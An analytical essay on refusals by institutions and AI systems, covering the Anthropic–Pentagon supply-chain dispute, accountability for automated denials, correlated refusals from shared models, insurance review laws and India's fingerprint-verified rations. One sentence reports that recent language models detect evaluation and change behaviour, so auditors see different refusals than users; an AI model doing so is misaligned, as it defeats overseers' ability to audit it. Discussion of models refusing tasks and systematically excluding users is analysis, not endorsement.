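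On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. The majority also rejected the claim that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

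The majority's reading makes it hard to separate an open refusal from sabotage, because much of the difference between them lies in honesty and motive, though to a commander a tool has failed even when the reasons are honourable. Developers generally train their models not to do some things, so this part of the definition could apply to almost any of them. The government must still find a significant risk to national security, and the majority thought the department had ample support for its finding.

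On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On November 18, the administration urged the court to reject the request because the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

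The department was also refusing to do business with Anthropic. It may decline to buy a product that won't do what it needs, and keeping that product out of its contractors' military work arguably falls within the same subject. But if it excluded Anthropic partly to discourage other companies from refusing, it used the exclusion as leverage. Lin's finding about a public example suggests it did, though the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the retaliation claim.

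Congress had already put some limits in the statute the D.C. Circuit applied. The Secretary must consider less intrusive measures, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond, though the department claimed the matter was too urgent to wait. According to the petition, the majority excused any procedural failings because the company's response would not have changed the Secretary's decision. Courts often overlook harmless errors, but this reasoning is uncomfortable here because an official who has already made up his mind would have the least duty to follow the procedures.

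### How long a refusal lasts

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs. The police investigated and cleared him. Google was still refusing to restore the account when Kashmir Hill reported his story in the New York Times in August 2022.

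Google had reason to act quickly on such a suspicion. But once the police had cleared him, it needed more than the original alarm to justify continuing the refusal. If it had other evidence, that evidence would have had to justify the closure.

A refusal should generally last only as long as the reason for it. A bank that declines a woman because she earns too little should reconsider when she earns more. A missed payment can't be undone, so the law sometimes sets a time limit instead. In the United States, credit reporting agencies must drop most negative items after seven years. Lenders lose some information, but old missed payments don't count against people permanently.

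Anthropic suggests a much shorter period in one of its examples. If a user asks Claude how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Claude should not tell him, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he says he was joking. This seems sensible, since someone who meant it would also say he was joking. If the company closed his account over the same remark, a bad joke could affect him for years, so the company would need better evidence.

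A system should reconsider a refusal when it receives new facts, not when someone keeps asking. A chatbot that gives in the fifth time someone asks only rewards stubbornness. But when the claimant with the worn fingertips comes back with a passport, she gives the department new evidence to consider.

The timing of a refusal also matters. Anthropic wants Claude to raise doubts before it starts a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. If a model stops halfway through moving a clinic's records to a new system, the doctors may be worse off than if it had never started.

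### Innkeepers and carriers

In 1835 an English court convicted an innkeeper named Ivens of turning away a traveller who had arrived near midnight on a Sunday. The household was in bed, and the traveller had declined to give his name. Justice Coleridge told the jury that neither fact was an excuse. An innkeeper with room had to take in a traveller who could pay, unless the traveller was drunk or behaving badly.

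English common law placed a similar duty on common carriers, which are businesses that offer to transport goods or passengers for anyone. Most other traders could choose their customers.

One explanation for an innkeeper's duty to accept travellers is that they had few alternatives. A traveller turned away from the only inn at midnight may have to sleep by the road. Another explanation is that an innkeeper invites the public in, so he cannot then choose whom to accept. This would explain why the duty applied even in a town with five inns.

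A chatbot open to anyone resembles an inn in that both invite the public. But most of the chatbot's users are not stranded, and they may ask for almost anything, whereas a traveller only wanted a bed. The common-law duty to take in travellers never required an innkeeper to do whatever his guests wanted. A similar duty might forbid a chatbot's operator to exclude people arbitrarily, while leaving the chatbot free to decline particular tasks.

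### The same refusal everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions by private companies become a moral problem when they systematically exclude the same people. One company's arbitrary decision is usually not morally wrong in itself. Suppose an employer's software rejects people because of the typeface on their CVs. The reason is silly, but the applicants had no right to that job and can apply for others. If many employers buy the same software, or different software based on the same data, one quirk can exclude the same people from much of the job market.

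Suppose 100,000 people apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender refuses 20% of them. If the lenders decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If they all use one model, all ten refuse the same 20,000 people.

| | Ten independent lenders | Ten lenders using one model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants each lender refuses | 20,000 | 20,000 |
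| Average refusals per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Applicants refused at least once | about 89,300 | 20,000 |
| Applicants refused by all ten | about 0.01 | 20,000 |

An audit of any one lender would find the same refusal rate whether the lenders decide independently or share a model. If they decide independently, most applicants are refused by at least one lender, but there is only about a 1% chance that even one applicant out of 100,000 is refused by all of them. If they share a model, a fifth of applicants are refused by every lender and the rest by none.

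Real lenders' decisions aren't independent, because lenders look at the same incomes and debts, and some people cannot afford a loan from anyone. Suppose 12,000 of the applicants could not repay and every lender rightly refuses them. Each lender also wrongly refuses 8,000 of the other 88,000, or one in eleven. If these mistakes are independent, almost nobody who could repay is refused by all ten lenders, but if the lenders share a model, they all refuse the same 8,000 people.

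A more accurate shared model might not solve this. If it cut the mistakes from 8,000 to 3,000, each lender would make better decisions, but 3,000 creditworthy people would still have nowhere to borrow, compared with almost none when ten less accurate lenders made their mistakes separately.

Even a few independent lenders make a large difference. In the original example, if nine lenders use the shared model and one decides independently, the share of applicants whom everyone refuses falls from 20% to 4%. With three independent lenders, it falls to 0.16%. A regulator could therefore protect borrowers by making sure that some lenders use another method, without banning the shared model. A lender could also have a person reconsider refusals, provided the person doesn't simply defer to the score.

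A limit based on alternatives is harder to apply than the other limits, because no single lender caused the exclusion and a lender may not know what software its competitors use. The software's supplier is better placed to know, because it has a list of its customers.

Language models could create a similar problem. Lazar notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give businesses access to their models, which the businesses adapt for their own products. A user who is refused by one company's assistant may try another company's and unknowingly reach the same model. Anthropic's rule that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can go elsewhere, is useful only if the alternatives don't rely on the same model. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It warns that Claude can repeat an error across many conversations, and says that Claude's choices about how to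 respond are like policies.

### Limits that the refuser sets for itself

Developers wrote most of the limits on their models' refusals, and they can rewrite them. Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) offers a reason to worry about this. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) explains domination as living under another agent's uncontrolled power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Republican theorists say he is never free, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, he might seem free on any day when the master leaves him alone.

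By this reasoning, a company whose refusals were all reasonable could still dominate people who depended on it and had no control over what it refused next. A shopkeeper doesn't dominate customers who can easily go elsewhere, because they don't depend on him. Republicans share Creel and Hellman's concern about alternatives, but they would object to the power itself, even before anyone had misused it.

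Maas finds three sources of domination in AI systems used in areas such as healthcare and public administration. Developers have much more power over decisions than the people those decisions affect. The systems are opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. Wider social structures strengthen developers and leave others with little ability to contest what developers do. She doubts that developers can solve this by making a system more explainable or by voluntarily consulting the people it affects.

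Anthropic's constitution is a fairly clear example of a refuser setting its own limits. The company publishes the document and explains much of its reasoning, but expects to revise it and may train Claude on narrower guidelines that it doesn't broadly publish. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who points out that no outside court enforces the constitution's norms.

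Limits of this kind are still worth having. When a rule is published, users know what to expect and critics can notice if the company breaks or weakens it. The company can also write a limit into a contract so that the other party can enforce it. But the people affected may not be parties to that contract. Americans the government might have surveilled had an interest in Anthropic's restriction but no say in whether the company kept it.

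Outside control is not automatically better. A commentary from the University of Oxford treats the Pentagon dispute as evidence of the need for "effective normative backstops" and mentions growing interest in human rights standards for AI. But a backstop consisting of a single official who could punish any company whose restrictions he disliked would be another uncontrolled power. Anthropic says the D.C. Circuit has created such a power, and Anthropic's users could make a similar complaint about the company.

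The innkeeper's duty avoided much of this problem because neither Ivens nor his guest could decide when it applied or what it covered. The rule also specified which travellers Ivens could turn away, and a jury decided whether he had kept to it.

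## Who answers for an automated refusal

The traveller whom Ivens turned away knew which inn had refused him, and a court was willing to hear the case. The woman with the worn fingertips will find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the clerk, the supplier and the department can each blame the others.

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Someone other than the forum can impose these, so an ombudsman who can only make recommendations still counts as a forum if parliament may act on them. But Bovens says some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering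 information.

By this definition, a department that publishes its terminals' error rate is transparent but not yet accountable. Someone must also be able to ask why the rate is so high and penalize the department if its answer is inadequate.

### Why refusals are easy to miss

If a terminal pays $300 to an impostor, the payment appears in the department's accounts, and an auditor can trace it to a machine and a date. If the terminal rejects a woman who is entitled to the money, the department keeps the $300 and its accounts balance, so nothing in them prompts an auditor to ask about her.

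The terminal may have logged a failed match, but people also fail to match when they press at the wrong angle, and most of them succeed on the second attempt. Unless somebody records who went home unpaid, nobody reading the log can tell her case from theirs.

Some people never learn that they have missed an opportunity. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union brought against Facebook in 2018, alleging that its advertising tools let employers show job adverts only to men. The people who had missed out were hard to find because, as their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Strictly speaking, nobody refused these job seekers, since they had not applied. But an employer who hides a job from someone avoids having to reject her application and explain why.

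Even a complete record may not show who decided, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many officials handle a policy, and they often leave before anyone discovers that their ideas worked badly. An organisation's conduct can therefore result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The problem also affects actions, but many of these need someone to carry them out, such as the officer who makes an arrest, and a forum can start by questioning that person. A terminal can reject a claimant without anyone doing anything at the time.

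*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's three stages to existing ways of overseeing AI. It rates accountability as strained for COMPAS, the program that scores defendants. Trade secrecy hides how COMPAS works, and neither its developer nor the jurisdictions that use it have to justify its errors before a regular forum. Some jurisdictions have withdrawn such tools after criticism, however. Accountability for AI medical devices gets the top rating, because manufacturers must report to the FDA, a database collects reports of harm, and the agency can order recalls. These ratings are one analyst's judgments, but they suggest that it helps to have somewhere to report harm.

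A benefits department could keep a similar database of people who left its terminals unpaid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable record that follows information from its source through a recommendation and a decision to an action and its effects. When the system refuses a claim, the action and its effects are the easiest entries to leave blank. The software would have to record that it paid nothing, and someone would have to find out later whether the claimant was entitled to the money and how she managed without it.

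Records may be less useful for the most capable language models. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. An auditor who sends a chatbot 1,000 test requests might therefore see different refusals than its users do.

### Whether anyone made a decision

Appeals usually require a decision to appeal against, so a refuser can try to avoid them by arguing that nobody made one. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that this argument can succeed.

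Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. He asked it to cancel the interest. After some phone calls, an officer typed details into a template, and the software produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which included an estimated interest charge. The officer had not read it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had sent the letter in error and refused to cancel most of the interest.

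Two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle his whole debt, but they still ruled against him. They held that to cancel the interest, an official had to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, so nobody had made the decision that the letter announced.

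Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would take its outward act for a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a mistake in the typed copy, Kerr thought it would still have been a decision. He saw no difference when the mistake came from a template. He also doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and pointed out that a statute on business names already treats some decisions made by computers as the agency's own.

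The letter in Pintarich was favourable, so what the case means for refusals can only be inferred. If a benefits office's software sends out a rejection that nobody has considered, then on the majority's test the office has arguably decided nothing, and the claimant has no decision to appeal. But her application is still waiting, and Australian law lets people go to court when an agency fails to make a decision it has a duty to make. The majority's test could therefore help her, if she somehow found out that nobody had considered her case.

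Still, the test favours the office. If an outcome counts as a decision only when somebody has considered it, a claimant who was approved without consideration loses what she thought she had won. One who was refused without consideration still has nothing, and the office keeps the money until somebody considers her application.

The majority accepted that a mental process might not be necessary for a decision in every context, and discussed a Western Australian case in which two organisations had applied to hold beach polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one permit, and a court held that it had thereby decided to refuse the other, whether or not it had considered that application separately. On this reasoning, if ranking software picks 50 tenants for 50 flats from 900 applicants and the landlord accepts its list, the landlord has refused the other 850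 people, even though nobody read their applications.

A credit-scoring firm called SCHUFA tried a different defence, that its business partners made the actual decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

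EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The German court that referred the case worried that SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision would leave people without an explanation of their scores. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

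The CJEU closed this gap. Ashurst's *CJEU considers credit score an automated individual decision under the GDPR* explains that the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include setting a credit score. According to National Law Review, the court rejected SCHUFA's claim that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. A score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether an exemption in national law covered SCHUFA's scoring.

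The Australian and European courts were answering different legal questions, so their rulings don't contradict each other. But the Australian majority looked for an official's mental process of deciding, while the CJEU looked at how far the score determined the outcome. The CJEU's approach suits automated refusals better. If clerks always follow the terminal, the rejection can count as a decision even though nobody has thought about the woman, and the company that produced the score may have to answer for it.

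The word "strongly" is the weak point of the European test. A lender that follows the score in 98% of cases presumably meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in 60% does. A lender could also have an employee look at every rejection and then say that software did not make the decision alone, though whether this would be true depends on what the employee does.

### The machine, its maker, the operator and the official

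A terminal can provide a log, and a language model can answer questions about what it did, but neither has anything to lose. An operator can retrain a system or switch it off, which may prevent further mistakes but does not compensate anyone. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also argue that accountability is part of governing itself, and that some decisions must keep a human answerable however capable the software is. On this view, someone would have to answer even for a terminal that never made a mistake. That seems right, because a claimant may want to challenge the rule itself as well as how the terminal applies it.

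The supplier may understand the system best. SCHUFA, for example, was the only party that could have explained its score. But a supplier contracts with the department, not the claimant, and may not know that the department sends people home after a failed scan instead of looking at their papers. The supplier can reasonably answer for a defective sensor, but not for that policy.

The operator chose both the software and the policy. In the benefits case, the department also owes the claimant her money, so she should be able to claim it without first proving whose mistake it was. Bovens calls this corporate accountability. It lets a forum treat an organisation as a single actor, but everyone inside may assume the problem belongs to someone else.

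A forum can also pursue individuals, for example by holding the person at the top answerable for everyone, as parliaments do with ministers. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, mentions a Dutch system that wrongly accused 20,000 families of child benefit fraud, a scandal that reportedly ended a government. Losing office is a serious consequence, but it does not show which official should have noticed the problem. Bovens thinks it is fairer for a forum deciding on punishment to judge each official by what she contributed.

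There is a good case for tracing every refusal to a named office, such as the department's head of identity checks. The claimant would know where to complain. The office would outlast the people who held it, so someone would still have to answer for a decision after its author left. Complaints would also collect in one place, where staff might notice a pattern, such as 40 failed scans among retired farm workers. This matters because, as Engstrom observes, individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems. In Michigan, an algorithm called MiDAS wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud and left them only a few days to respond. Correcting one person's record would not have stopped the algorithm from wrongly flagging others.

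The person named as responsible for a refusal may only sign it. If an official receives 900 refusals a day and can't change the minimum score, her name on a letter is weak evidence of who decided. She may be there only to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Engin and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a human's formal presence is enough for accountability.

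This objection is a reason to choose the office carefully. The clerk is easiest to find but has the least power over the result. The department should name an office that can change the minimum score and pay people whose scans fail, and give it enough staff to do both. A forum can then check whether the office uses these powers by asking how often it has overruled the software. If it never has, either the software almost never refuses people wrongly or nobody is reviewing its refusals.

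Accountability also has drawbacks. Engstrom warns that new procedures can weaken an already overcautious government, and that wealthy groups are often better than poor ones at exploiting those procedures. American law also deliberately keeps some refusals away from judges, such as the decision not to enforce the drug laws in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Naming an office costs little, but staffing it to review refusals properly could be expensive.

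### A human for "no" but not for "yes"

Several American states now let insurers use software to approve medical treatment but require a person to deny it. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids insurers' reviewers to let an automated system make such a denial, even partly. Arizona's law, also passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent medical judgment.

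Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has a similar rule in a trial called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a few treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes and a type of knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare not pay. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings.

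Such rules assume that a denial needs more justification than an approval. That makes sense for health insurance, because patients have usually paid for their cover, and an insurer that wrongly denies a claim is like the bank that withholds a deposit. Insurers also have more reason to look for claims their software wrongly approved, which lose them money, than for claims it wrongly denied, which save them money.

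Approvals can also do harm. A patient may undergo surgery she did not need, and other people's premiums help pay for it. But the patient's own doctor has requested the treatment before an insurer approves it, while a denial might involve no clinician at all unless a rule requires a human. This is a better reason for treating denials and approvals differently than the idea that approvals are harmless.

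An insurer can also get around a rule that covers only denials by having its software leave a request pending or keep asking for more records until the patient gives up. California's rule also covers delays, for this or a similar reason, and other legislators would be wise to copy it.

It is less clear whether requiring a person to review denials works. If software recommends 1,000 denials and 200 are mistakes, a doctor who catches half the mistakes gets 100 patients their treatment. A doctor who always agrees with the software catches none, and may make things worse, because a denial with a doctor's name on it is harder to dispute.

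There is reason to expect human reviewers to agree with automated refusals too often. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had picked out claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed this account and said the system helped it pay doctors faster. If the report is accurate, the doctors made these decisions only in a formal sense.

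Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms as these policies expect. He also thought such policies could make faulty software seem legitimate, and wanted agencies to show that human oversight worked before relying on it.

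Human review looks more promising on appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these denials, but the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Another look can therefore change many results, although the reversal rate may not hold for all denials, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reviewer on appeal may have new evidence and someone arguing for the patient, whereas the person who signs the original denial may have only a recommendation to go on and a long queue of other cases.

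The state laws are too new for good evidence on whether they reduce wrongful denials. A state could test its reviewers by mixing in some requests that a panel of doctors has already judged sound, each with a false recommendation to deny, and counting how many the reviewers approve anyway. Insurers could run the same test, but those that save money by denying requests have little reason to publish the results.

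### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

Some of the best evidence on refusals at the counter comes from a food programme in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Households with a ration card can buy government-supplied grain very cheaply from local dealers. Some of the grain never reaches the households, often because dealers sell it elsewhere. To prevent this, the state gave dealers machines that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, India's national identity database.

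Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state to evaluate the machines, and published the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). In 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries, they randomly assigned 87 to introduce the fingerprint requirement early and 45 to introduce it later. They then measured leakage, the difference between how much grain the government had sent and how much a sample of households said they had received.

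On its own, the fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage. It made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household. It did the most harm to the roughly one quarter of households that had not linked anyone's Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment. The value of the food they received fell by 10%.

One likely reason leakage did not fall is that a dishonest dealer can steal grain without inventing customers. He can scan a real customer's fingerprint and then give her less than she is due. The scan shows that she came to the shop, but not how much grain she received.

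In July 2017 the state also began using the machines' records to work out how much unsold grain each dealer should have, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. If a dealer had already sold his surplus elsewhere, he could pass some of the shortfall on to his customers. The evidence for this second reform is weaker, because the state introduced it in the early and late subdistricts at the same time.

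Most of the households that lost food under the second reform were not the ones stealing it. A supporter of the machines could still say that the reform saved a great deal of public money and that some loss to households was acceptable. Even then, the state could at least have spent part of the savings on finding and compensating the households that lost food.

On paper, people whose scans failed could use a one-time password sent to a registered phone, or the dealer could serve them and record their names in an exceptions register. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 also provides for a grievance officer in each district, a food commission in each state, and payments to people who do not receive the grain they are entitled to. In Bovens's terms, the officers and commissions are forums, and the payments are consequences.

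Using these remedies was harder. A household without a registered phone could not use the password, and the register depended on a dealer who might profit by keeping the grain. A formal complaint could cost a poor family a day's wages and a bus fare over a few kilos of rice. The experiment measured households' losses but was not designed to test whether any of these remedies restored them.

Even when a refusal becomes public, the refuser can dispute what it caused. In September 2017, 11-year-old Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand. Her family said she had gone without food for days after officials cancelled their ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Officials said she had died of malaria. The following month, the central government told states not to cancel ration cards or deny people food merely because they had no Aadhaar number.

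The dealers' machines recorded only the people who collected food, so the records could not show how much other households had lost. The researchers learned this by interviewing people at home. A benefits department could do the same with a random sample of claimants who left its terminals without being paid.
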